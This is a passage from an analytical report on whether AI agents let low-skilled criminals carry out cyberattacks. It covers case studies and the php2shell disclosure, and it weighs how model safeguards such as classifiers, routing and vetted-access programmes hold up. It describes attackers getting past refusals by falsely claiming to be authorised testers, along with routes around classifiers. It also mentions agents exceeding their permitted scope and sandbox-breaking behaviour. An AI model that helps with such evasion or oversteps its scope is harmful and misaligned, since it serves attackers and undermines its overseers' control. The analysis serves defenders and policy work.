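Reuters checked part of the report by examining the activity on Cairn and identifying victims that NorForge had not named. The companies' replies, summarised in PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026), make the break-ins seem more modest than the victims' prominence might suggest. The farm machinery maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the attacker had got into a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins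 said it was investigating a site run for it by an outside supplier.

It is hard to tell how skilled the operator was. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes the attacks as beyond petty criminals with borrowed tools. Even if that is true, the operator may have had little skill, since Cairn's agents did much of the work. To judge his skill, we would need to know what he did when the agents got stuck.

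At least nine South Korean banks were attacked in late September. The security company CrowdStrike concluded that one person had probably carried out the attacks from China using Claude Code and ARTEX, a publicly available security-testing tool developed in China. According to Geo News' *China-based hacker used AI agent, Claude Code to target South Korean banks* (2026), Shinhan Bank said that information on 25,000 customers had leaked, while KB Kookmin Bank reported a leak affecting 119.

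This attacker, like the one in the OALABS case, asked Claude to prepare a CV for jobs in cyber security. The CV gave his age as 26, but CrowdStrike warned that its details could be false and could not identify him for certain. He also asked Claude where he might sell the data, so he may have known more about breaking into banks than about the criminal market. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike emphasised how quickly AI had let one person attack many organisations, though that speed would be just as useful to an expert.

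That October, South Korean police said they had arrested a man with no background in IT, in what appears to be a separate case involving about 90 organisations. That makes him closer to a complete beginner than anyone else described here. But we can't tell from his background how much of the work AI did, because he could have bought stolen logins or rented other people's tools. Establishing AI's share would take his logs or evidence presented in court.

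An operator at the other extreme, whom the security company Acronis believes to be Taiwanese, combined public testing platforms with 12 agents of his own and attacked hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* quotes the researchers as saying that many professionals aspire to build such a system. Even so, his agents found 489 targets across 45 Thai universities and took data from only three. A long list of targets is easy to produce with AI and is weak evidence of how many an attacker can get into.

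### Published fixes and exploits

In all the break-ins described so far where the entry method is known, attackers used flaws that were already public, or weak passwords and similar neglect. AI can make newly published flaws more dangerous by shortening the time it takes to build an exploit. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers described a criminal tool that does this automatically. It watches for security updates, compares the software before and after each one to find what the developers fixed, then writes an exploit and uses it on systems that have not installed the update.

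The criminals used it mainly against French media, entertainment and education websites. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in Entrevue's *Autonomous AI agents used to hack French sites, Google sounds the alarm* that working backwards from a fix is much easier than finding a zero-day. Some of the exploits failed, but that matters little to criminals who can try another website.

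The same article describes an AI-assisted campaign that was already targeting hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers, became public. GreyNoise, the monitoring company that observed the campaign, counted targets rather than successful break-ins.

Google's account gives more detail about the tool than about the people who used it. Whoever combined several models and agents into a system that could run by itself was probably skilled, but once it worked, an accomplice could have operated it with little training. BabidiGhost's attacks followed this pattern, but no evidence links an unskilled operator to the French websites.

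Attackers can sometimes use an exploit that someone else has already published. In 2026, for example, people published exploits for three Linux flaws known as CopyFail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. AI adds little when such an exploit runs unchanged, though a model could still help a beginner get the initial access that local privilege escalation requires.

The US government keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited in practice. A listing is good evidence that somebody has used the flaw, so when a Linux flaw is listed, owners of affected systems have reason to update quickly. However, the catalogue does not record how skilled the attackers were or whether they had help from AI.

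BabidiGhost did not need any of the three. His agent reached the insurer's customer records through a program that already had access to them, and the municipal files through an administrator's login. Root access would have given the agent more control over the machines, but he could get the data he wanted without it. Thieves with similar aims may have little reason to exploit the kernel.

### New flaws found by criminals

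There is much less evidence of low-skilled attackers using AI to find zero-days, flaws that nobody knew about. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to find one in a web administration tool, a program for managing computers through a browser. The case is important because it shows criminals, not just researchers, using AI to find new flaws. But such a tool runs on top of the operating system, so the flaw was not in the kernel. Many criminals are also experienced hackers who could find flaws without AI.

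CyberCartel, an experienced group that has attacked Latin American businesses since at least 2012, may also have found new flaws with AI. The security start-up Straiker obtained a copy of the group's database, which listed more than 200 flaws in the websites and internal systems of financial companies. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*, a Turkish account, adds that some of them had never been documented. A flaw in a bank's own website usually affects only that bank, so finding one is a narrower discovery than finding a new kernel flaw.

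Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, read the AI sessions of a range of attackers. It found that some, whom it described as sophisticated, had assembled a steady supply of zero-days to disclose or sell.

No public case up to early December 2026 appears to show a non-expert using AI to find a new kernel flaw and then exploiting it in an attack. The closest was a failed attempt in Operation Snowball to exploit a years-old flaw in a tool that comes with Linux but is not part of the kernel.

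There could be several reasons why no case is known. Developers restrict access to the best models. Attackers also have many easier ways in, which may matter most for unskilled attackers, who have no reason to spend money searching for a new flaw while old ones still work. Finally, defenders would struggle to catch an attacker using an unknown kernel exploit because they would not know what to look for, so it is risky to conclude that this has never happened.

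### How much the attackers' skill mattered

Talos concluded from the same sessions that an attacker's skill largely determines how much AI helps. Unskilled attackers could build working malware, but it did little and they could not improve it. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the sessions came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and that hackers of every skill level were using AI, mostly hosted models, to develop attacks and find flaws.

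This seems to conflict with BabidiGhost's theft of 1.2 million people's data. One explanation is that Talos was judging the quality of attackers' tools, while in Belgium a supplier had protected its server so badly that even poor tools would have worked. The agent in that case also repaired its own tools when they failed, which removes some of the limits Talos observed in people who could not update theirs.

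Investigators used to infer an attacker's skill from the quality of their tools, but Anthropic warns that this no longer works. An AI agent may have written a polished program for someone who could not read it. It is just as easy to wrongly assume that an attacker who relies on AI is unskilled. Trend Micro described a Russian speaker who controlled a network of infected computers, including machines at what seems to be a doctor's office, entirely by asking an AI in ordinary language. This person may have been unable to type the commands or may have found it more convenient to ask.

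The best evidence of low skill is therefore that an attacker fails at a simple task without the agent, as BabidiGhost did when searching for his own files. Vague instructions are weaker evidence, especially when they work, because even a skilled attacker has no reason to write a precise request if the agent can fill in the details.

Even when an attacker clearly had little skill, it is uncertain how much AI helped, because there is no record of what he could have done without it. The OALABS attacker might have managed a few of his 14 break-ins with public scanning tools, but probably not all of them, given how often he left the agent to research the target, write the exploit and collect the data. AI probably helped BabidiGhost a lot too, given his range of targets and his dependence on the agent.

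### Whose logs come to light

Researchers learned about most of these attackers because the attackers made a mistake.

| Case | Best evidence of the operator's skill | How investigators learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Gave the agent a guide to preferred methods | Anthropic investigated misuse of its own model |
| OALABS case | Left most technical details to the agent | The owner of a hijacked server copied the files |
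| BabidiGhost | Could not find his agent's output | His server was open to the internet |
| Operation Snowball | Set limits within the victim's network | The agent's files were open to the internet |
| Cairn break-ins | Unclear | The control panels were open to the internet |
| South Korean banks | Unclear | CrowdStrike analysed agent sessions and attack servers |
| Attacks on French websites | Used an elaborate automated tool | A server was open to the internet |
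| Acronis case | Built a system of 12 agents | A server was misconfigured |
| CyberCartel | Active since at least 2012 | Straiker obtained a copy of the group's database |

In five of the nine cases, the attacker had left a server, control panel or set of files exposed. In a sixth, the attacker kept his agents on someone else's machine, and the owner noticed them. Attackers who secure their own servers are much less likely to appear in such a table.

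Inexperienced people are probably more likely to make these mistakes, so the public cases may overstate the share of low-skilled people among attackers who use AI. But skilled attackers can make them too. The Acronis operator built a complicated system and still exposed more than 90,000 files.

The sample also leaves out people who failed early. A beginner who asks an agent to attack a company, gets nowhere and gives up leaves no victim to report the crime and seldom interests a security firm. There could be a handful of such people for each known attacker, or thousands. The known cases therefore show that some low-skilled attackers can succeed, but not how often, which a trial would measure. Anthropic and OpenAI could supply some of the missing data, because they can see failed attempts on their own services.

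The companies that publish these reports usually sell security products, so an alarming case is good advertising. This affects which cases they choose and which number goes in the headline, though it doesn't mean that they invent evidence. In the CyberCartel case, for example, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* describes passwords and details stolen from more than 400 institutions. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* explains that 400 is the number of institutions the group targeted, and that nobody has independently verified the findings for all of them. The news outlet The Information confirmed that it had seen records stolen from one.

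Similar numbers in the other cases need the same care, because "targeted" can mean only an automated search for weaknesses, and "breached" can refer to a support website with nothing confidential on it. The firmest evidence comes from organizations outside the security company: the banks that disclosed how many customers were affected, the companies that answered Reuters, and the Belgian municipalities that had to write to their residents.

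## From a working exploit to actual harm

If a shortage of exploits had been holding criminals back, making exploits easier to get should soon produce many more victims. Hacktron thinks other obstacles matter too, because "hacking something and making money from it are different problems". The php2shell flaws of October 2026 are a good test because they affected the software behind most websites, they became known worldwide at once, and criminals had strong reasons to use them.

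### What followed the php2shell disclosure

The two flaws let someone without an account run code on a web server and affect versions of PHP going back to 2012. Details leaked onto the forum Hacker News on 20 October, two days before the planned disclosure, according to Pentest-Tools.com's *PHP2Shell* (2026). PHP's developers released a fix the next day. Japan's prime minister urged people to install it, and several governments took websites offline as a precaution. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that Japanese banks also went offline.

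Attackers reacted just as quickly. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the fix, hundreds of thousands within two hours of the disclosure, and eventually millions. Yet on 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said none had worked.

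Two days later, Adel Karimi of the AI search company Perplexity caught attackers running commands on his honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026) reports 35 successes across three servers, all set up in a way that made the attack easier. These successes proved that an exploit could work, but not that it would work on a typical website.

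The security company Dream reported the first confirmed victims on 26 October. It had found the tools and logs of an attacker, probably working for the Chinese state, who had taken over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and a server used to manage firewalls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that Palo Alto's researchers verified the findings. In early November there was still no sign of a large-scale compromise, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026), a Japanese article that draws on an analysis by the security company Kaspersky.

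| Measure | php2shell |
|---|---|
| Servers still vulnerable in early November | About 29 million |
| Attempted attacks by 22 October | Millions |
| Successful attacks on Karimi's honeypots | 35 |
| Systems taken over in Dream's case | 25 |
| Financial losses | No known public total |

The first figure comes from the scanning company Censys. VirusTotal, which counts differently, found only 5.1 million servers running PHP at all, but that is still far more than the number of known victims. The true number of compromised systems is probably higher than 25. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of a ransomware group using php2shell to get into organisations through their firewalls, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026). He did not say how many organisations.

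### Why an exploit for one server fails on the next

Hacktron's main explanation, that attackers must adapt the exploit to each target, fits what Dream found. The exploit corrupts memory, and the memory layout differs between builds of PHP. The attacker in Dream's findings obtained the firewall's software, mapped the memory layout of nine versions and tested the exploit in a lab.

According to Clubic's *PHP2Shell*, the attacker found about 19,000 of these firewalls on the internet, identified the software version on about 5,000, and picked 240 that looked suitable in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Even with good preparation and a tailored exploit, the attacker gained control of only 24 of the 240, or one in ten.

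Other attackers seem to have sent exploits that had little chance of working. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* mentions an attack on another flaw disclosed that week, in the decompression software Brotli. When the monitoring company ELLIO replayed the attack in its lab, the last stage failed all 50 times. The internet address behind the attack had earlier taken part in php2shell activity. If many attackers were like this one, the millions of attempts are better evidence of how easy it is to send an exploit than of how easy it is to break in.

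Criminals were much more successful that month with four flaws in Plex, a program for streaming films and music from one's own computer. A researcher published a description on 16 October, and by the next day attackers were installing programs that mine cryptocurrency. Plex had released a fix more than two months earlier, but many users run it at home and rarely update it. In 2024, attackers also began exploiting an easier PHP flaw within a day. It let them pass commands straight to the operating system, and Security Affairs reports that these attackers also used it to install miners.

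These cases make it unlikely that criminals had no use for hijacked PHP servers. Criminals also tried to recruit such servers into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, but the security company Sophos blocked the attack, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. They mostly failed to get the servers, as one would expect if the exploit was hard to adapt.

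An agent could remove much of this obstacle. Two hosted models in Hacktron's test succeeded in adapting a working exploit to a new server. One took about three and a half hours and cost $100, and the other took about six hours and cost $131. This is cheap if the target is a bank, but probably too expensive if the attacker will only use the server to mine cryptocurrency. The cost per victim falls when an attacker can adapt an exploit once and reuse it on many targets, as with firewalls, whose makers ship the same software to thousands of customers. This may be why the confirmed victims were firewalls and not ordinary websites.

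### The missing foothold

The firewall attacks also show that a kernel exploit can be just one step in an attack. The PHP flaws gave the attacker only the limited rights of the web server. To become root, the attacker then used Fragnesia, one of the Linux kernel flaws whose exploits had been published earlier in the year.

Palo Alto said that the only known way to exploit Fragnesia on its firewalls was to use php2shell first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* (2026). So, as far as anyone knows, a public kernel exploit was useless against these devices from May until October. The root exploits from OpenAI's kernel run would also be useless there without a foothold.

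But a firewall is unusually hard to get a foothold on, because only a few administrators have accounts on it. In a company with thousands of employees, an attacker can try to steal or buy any employee's password. The need for a foothold therefore protects some machines well, but it does not make local exploits harmless in general.

### Selling, laundering and the risk of prison

Hacktron also points out that stolen source code and customer data are hard to turn into money, whereas cryptocurrency and access to paid AI models are easy. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers have seen stolen AI access lead to fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and total losses of $1 million in some cases. A thief who resells the access at a discount would earn less than the victim loses.

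Attackers can make money without selling stolen data, so the difficulty of selling it does not explain why php2shell had so few victims. In June 2026, criminals used a simpler flaw in Palo Alto firewalls, which let them skip the login, to attack companies with Qilin, ransomware that its makers rent out. The Hacker News' *Qilin Ransomware Attackers Exploit PAN-OS Authentication Bypass for Initial Access* (2026) reports that some attackers quickly locked the victim's files without stealing data, while others stole data first. Access to such a firewall was clearly valuable to criminals, so they would probably have used php2shell the same way if it had worked as reliably.

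The people who attacked Plex servers and deployed Qilin risked prison, so fear of prison cannot explain the difference between those flaws and php2shell either. It could still help explain why there is less crime overall than the number of vulnerable machines would allow. Many people with the skill to break in have well-paid legal jobs and a lot to lose. Someone who gets the skill from an agent may have less to lose, so the risk of prison could deter non-experts less than it has deterred experts.

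An agent could do much of the work between the break-in and the payment, such as researching victims and setting ransoms, and some already have. It would have more trouble with steps that depend on other people. A victim can refuse to pay, a buyer of stolen data may not trust a stranger, and an exchange may ask who owns the cryptocurrency. An agent can explain how criminals launder money, but its user still needs accounts and accomplices, and still risks prison.

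Criminals can pay others to help turn an exploit into actual harm, but ransomware services have to decide which newcomers to trust, since any newcomer could be working for the police. If break-ins become easy, more attackers may come to depend on the same few services. Police who shut one down could then stop many attackers at once, including those whose AI agents did all the technical work.

### Attacks that nobody has noticed

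The known victims may also be a small part of the total. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, says confirmed break-ins usually come to light "weeks or months later". On 22 of the 24 firewalls, Dream's attacker only installed a backdoor, possibly to use later. A report from the security company CYFIRMA describes suspected North Korean hackers who scanned 216 servers slowly from 21 hijacked machines, abandoning any machine that a target began to block.

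Months can pass before an attack becomes public. CrowdStrike revealed in October 2026 that a Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a flaw in VMware's ESX, software that runs virtual machines, before anyone had fixed it. The most recent case CrowdStrike had seen was from early 2026. The flaw let the group reduce the system's logging of user activity, which made the attack harder to notice.

This explanation works better for spies than for ordinary criminals. A company that receives a ransom demand knows it has been attacked, and hundreds of such attacks would be hard to keep quiet. A large wave of php2shell ransomware would probably be visible six weeks after the disclosure. But criminals still have plenty of time. BabidiGhost was still taking over Metabase servers in 2026 through a flaw from 2023, and millions of PHP servers will probably stay vulnerable for years.

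Investigators can also make the opposite mistake of blaming a famous flaw for an attack that had another cause. Palo Alto's researchers first said that attackers had used php2shell to enter a European government agency, but later withdrew the claim because they could not confirm how the attackers had got in (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026).

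### More exploited flaws, but how many victims?

The best evidence that easier exploit development matters comes from figures that Google's threat researchers published on 30 September 2026. The researchers counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose about 70%, from 10.5 to 18. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google thinks that most of the growth came from N-days and that attackers may be using AI to study fixes and published exploits.

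AI is not the only possible cause. The number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, so attackers also had more to choose from. They exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, and Google warns that with counts this small, a single busy campaign can noticeably change a month's figure.

The number of zero-days rose less, from an average of eight a month to 11, although it reached 22 in August. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggested two reasons for the small rise. Either models were not yet good enough to find many important zero-days, or states and brokers were finding them with AI and keeping them secret, which he thought less likely. OpenAI's kernel run in mid-October makes the first explanation less plausible for the best models, but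 few attackers can use those models.

Zero-day attacks are also often used for spying rather than for profit. Google identified who first exploited 42 zero-days in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) reports that spyware companies were first to exploit 15 of them, states 12 and financially motivated criminals nine. More zero-days could therefore lead to more spying without any increase in theft or extortion.

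These figures count exploited flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that attackers used once against a ministry counts the same as one they used against thousands of companies. Losses also vary widely between attacks. A hijacked home computer may cost its owner some electricity, while one stolen customer database can affect a million people. Google's figures are good evidence that attackers are exploiting a wider range of flaws, but they don't measure how much harm this has caused.

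The time from disclosure to attack depends on whether one counts attempts or successes. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit php2shell on 17 October, four days before the fix, but was unsure whether it would have worked on a real server. The earliest confirmed victims date from 23 October, two days after the fix.

Google gives a clearer example, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software that an AI agent built by Hacktron discovered. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week. Attackers exploited the PHP flaw of 2024 just as quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google calls attacks on AI-discovered flaws an early indicator and not yet a trend.

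### When the aim is disruption

Someone who wants to cause damage avoids several obstacles that a thief faces, since they don't need to find a buyer, collect a ransom or launder money. They still risk arrest, but this may not deter someone who wants attention or has a state's protection. An AI agent that could replace a hacker's technical skill would therefore bring a vandal closer to their goal than it would bring a thief.

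Non-experts may not need a working exploit to cause harm. Someone put a Bitcoin key on a server vulnerable to php2shell and challenged the public to steal it. Hacktron had an exploit that worked on an almost identical machine, but could not use it on the real one for hours because other people's attempts kept crashing the server. Precautions against php2shell also took government websites and banks offline before anyone had confirmed a break-in.

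Lasting damage is harder to cause. A company with good backups can restore files that an attacker has deleted, and an attacker who breaks into an industrial system may not know how to make it fail. DomainTools' *MrHex* (2026) examines a group aligned with Iran that claimed to have attacked US industrial sites in September 2026. The group's videos suggest that it reached the control screen of at least one petroleum facility, but nobody has verified the explosions and contamination it claimed to have caused.

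## Whether safeguards on hosted models keep non-experts out

Most of the attackers whose AI sessions Cisco Talos read used hosted models, so the companies running those models had a chance to stop them. Refusals and bans should hold back non-experts most because, unlike experts, they can't do the work by hand when a model refuses.

### What each layer can see

Developers combine several safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes most of the safeguards now in use, which differ mainly in how much information they have access to.

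Developers first train the model itself to decline certain requests. The model has only the conversation as evidence, so it can take account of what users say about themselves but cannot check whether it is true. The attacker in the OALABS case falsely claimed to be an authorised tester and met very few refusals.

A classifier is a separate AI system that checks what goes into or comes out of the main model. Anthropic uses classifiers that stop the main model from responding when they detect likely misuse. OpenAI's classifiers check an answer while the model is still writing it. In riskier cases, they pause the answer so that a larger model can review the conversation. If the larger model rejects the answer, the user never sees it. Checking the answer helps when a harmless-looking question leads to a dangerous reply.

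Routing sends a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. An honest user who is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. An attacker may also get some help, so routing is safe only if the weaker model is much less dangerous or has good safeguards.

Account monitoring covers many conversations at once, which matters because some steps of a break-in look like ordinary programming or administration on their own. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that eligible customers can use the versions released in November without Anthropic retaining their data, while the 30-day rule applies to other customers. OpenAI looks across the conversations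 of flagged accounts, and both companies can ban users. But reviews take time, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows kernel flaw in 31 minutes. A ban the next day would be too late to prevent that exploit, although it could still disrupt the rest of the attack.

Identity checks are meant to establish who sent a request and whether they have permission to attack the target system, which a developer cannot learn from reading the request. Staged release means giving a model to a few trusted users before everyone else. The developer learns nothing about any particular user this way, but has time to improve the other safeguards, and software makers have time to fix flaws.

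### Why a defender and an attacker look alike

Suppose a bank hires someone to test its web server, and the tester asks a model to write an exploit for a known flaw and confirm that it works. A thief could send the same words. The only difference is that the bank agreed to the tester's attack, which a classifier cannot detect from the request.

Attackers are also rare among people who ask about security, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags are legitimate. If a model receives 1,000,000 security requests and 0.1% are malicious, a classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones.

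| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 |
| Let through | 50 | 979,020 |

Only 950 of the classifier's 20,930 flags, under 5%, are correct. If every request came from a different person and the developer banned every flagged user, it would ban about 21 honest users for each attacker.

A second check, like OpenAI's larger reviewing model, can raise the share of blocks that are correct. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the flags on malicious requests and clears 90% of the flags on legitimate ones, 855 malicious and 1,998 legitimate requests stay blocked, so about 30% of the remaining blocks are correct. But 145 malicious requests get through instead of 50.

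It also helps to look at whole accounts. If an attacker and an honest tester each send 100 requests, the classifier should flag about 95 of the attacker's and two of the tester's, which makes them easy to tell apart. But if the developer blocks each flagged request, about 87% of such testers will be blocked at least once. These figures assume that the classifier's mistakes are independent. In practice, the difference between the two accounts would be smaller, because real attackers send many requests that are harmless by themselves, and a disguise that works once may work again.

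### Fable and Mythos, one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic addresses the dual-use problem by offering the same model in two versions. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and gave Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

Fable's cyber classifiers cover exploits and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to another. Flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic made the classifiers strict so that it could release Fable sooner, and acknowledged that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. It expected the safeguards, which also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, to trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Most users never ask about exploits, so the rate for people who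 work in security is probably much higher.

Access to Mythos began with Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the original partners included large technology, cloud, security and financial firms. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It added partners in batches, in consultation with the US government, and promised a more systematic way to apply.

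Organisations doing beneficial work in cyber security can now apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Help Net Security, other business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether the customer fixes them. Claude Security limits what users can do with the model, so Anthropic has less need to vet each one.

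Strict classifiers have caused some odd results. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes Fable 5.1 treating a request to log in to a rented cloud server as high-risk and passing it to Opus 4.8, even though Fable had set up the user's cloud account itself. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, than with Fable 5.1.

In the example of a million requests, cutting wrongful flags by 60% would leave 7,992. If the classifier still caught 950 malicious requests, 10.6% of its flags would be correct, more than twice the earlier share. But a classifier would also block fewer requests if it missed more malicious ones. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Outsiders could judge this better if Anthropic published the share of malicious requests caught and the share of honest requests blocked for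 both versions.

The split also depends on the safeguards of Anthropic's other public models. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 publicly known flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. Anyone who got past Opus 5.5's safeguards would therefore have a tool nearly as good at finding flaws as the restricted Mythos 5.2, though the test did not measure skill at writing exploits.

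### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI divides its users more finely. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of the Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer layer of classifiers, for work such as reviewing code, studying malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red is for people with permission to write exploits and test systems by attacking them, and provides models trained for that work.

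Individuals and organisations can apply to both. OpenAI verifies their identity, requires a legal statement that their work is authorised, restricts what they may use the models for, and monitors them. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents anyone from logging in with only a stolen password. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* says the Red models require separate approval. OpenAI checks applicants' identity and whether they have legitimate work to do, so a beginner with an honest job could pass, and a skilled criminal with a false identity might too.

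OpenAI built a test to measure the difference between the levels. It uses advanced requests, such as asking the model to combine flaws into an exploit or gain higher privileges on a machine.

| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

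Removing the classifiers raised the share of answered requests by only half a percentage point, so the model's training alone stopped nearly all requests. This is encouraging evidence about beginners who ask plainly for an exploit, but weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the test measured how often the model responds, and OpenAI did not report what happened when users rephrased a refused request or lied about their purpose.

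GPT-6 Cyber, the model behind the large Linux run, is available only through Daybreak Red. International Business Times reports that OpenAI gave it first to selected customers, including security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, and planned to extend it to all approved Red users within weeks. Even for these customers, OpenAI blocks some requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure and checks that the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. By default, it also accepts automated requests only from approved networks, so a thief who stole a customer's login would also need access to the customer's network.

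An agent may do more than its user asks, even if the user has been vetted. OpenAI trained the new model to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. International Business Times reports that, without the usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its permitted scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. Exceeding the scope matters most for inexperienced users, who are less likely to notice that an agent is attacking the wrong machine.

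OpenAI's *Daybreak* also offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, intended for defenders who could not otherwise afford the service. Local governments, community banks, non-profits, infrastructure operators and maintainers of open-source software can register their interest.

### When OpenAI considers a model dangerous

OpenAI decides how much protection a model needs by rating its cyber capability. The top two ratings, "High" and "Critical", come from the Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging severe risks.

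ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes OpenAI's December 2025 description of its High level. A model reaches this level if it can develop a working zero-day remote exploit against a well-defended system, or give meaningful help with a complex, stealthy intrusion into a company or industrial site that is meant to have real-world effects.

The 2025 text of the framework sets the Critical threshold much higher than High. A model reaches Critical if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A model can reach High by helping a person who does much of the work, but the user of a Critical model needs hardly any skill. The Critical threshold therefore roughly describes a model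 that would let a non-expert carry out a serious attack.

The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, because the model could cause harm inside the company.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, below its Critical level. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and built some components of an exploit, but did not produce a complete attack by itself. However, Sol wrote the root exploits in OpenAI's July run on Linux, and Hacktron reports that the discoverer of php2shell was also using it. A model rated below Critical can therefore still help attackers do a lot of damage.

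In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, after safety tests suggested that it had reached the top level for cyber security, Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach that level. Two days later, the company began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited group of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users.

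OpenAI's Critical rating describes what Astra can do, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios, reporting on the September decision, said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Ordinary users can now chat with a model that OpenAI considers capable of serious attacks, so preventing them from using it to carry one out depends on the safeguards.

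Anthropic's public standard is less precise. In its June announcement, the company said that Mythos-class models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but gave no test for when a model crosses it. Both companies also judge their own models, although outside organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some of them before release.

### How well the blocks have held

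The cases described so far are poor evidence of how current classifiers perform. The OALABS attacker used Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the model's successor, Opus 4.6, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests, so Opus 4.5 probably had none either, and the low number of refusals he received mostly reflects the model's training.

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 had better results. When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they kept Fable from making any progress on a set of attack tasks. But Anthropic blocked flagged requests outright in this test, while a real user would have received a reply from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. The test therefore doesn't measure how much help a user could get from the service as a whole. RAND's researchers solved all their exercises with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which are older than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has safeguards too, but an outside tester found them less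 robust than Fable's.

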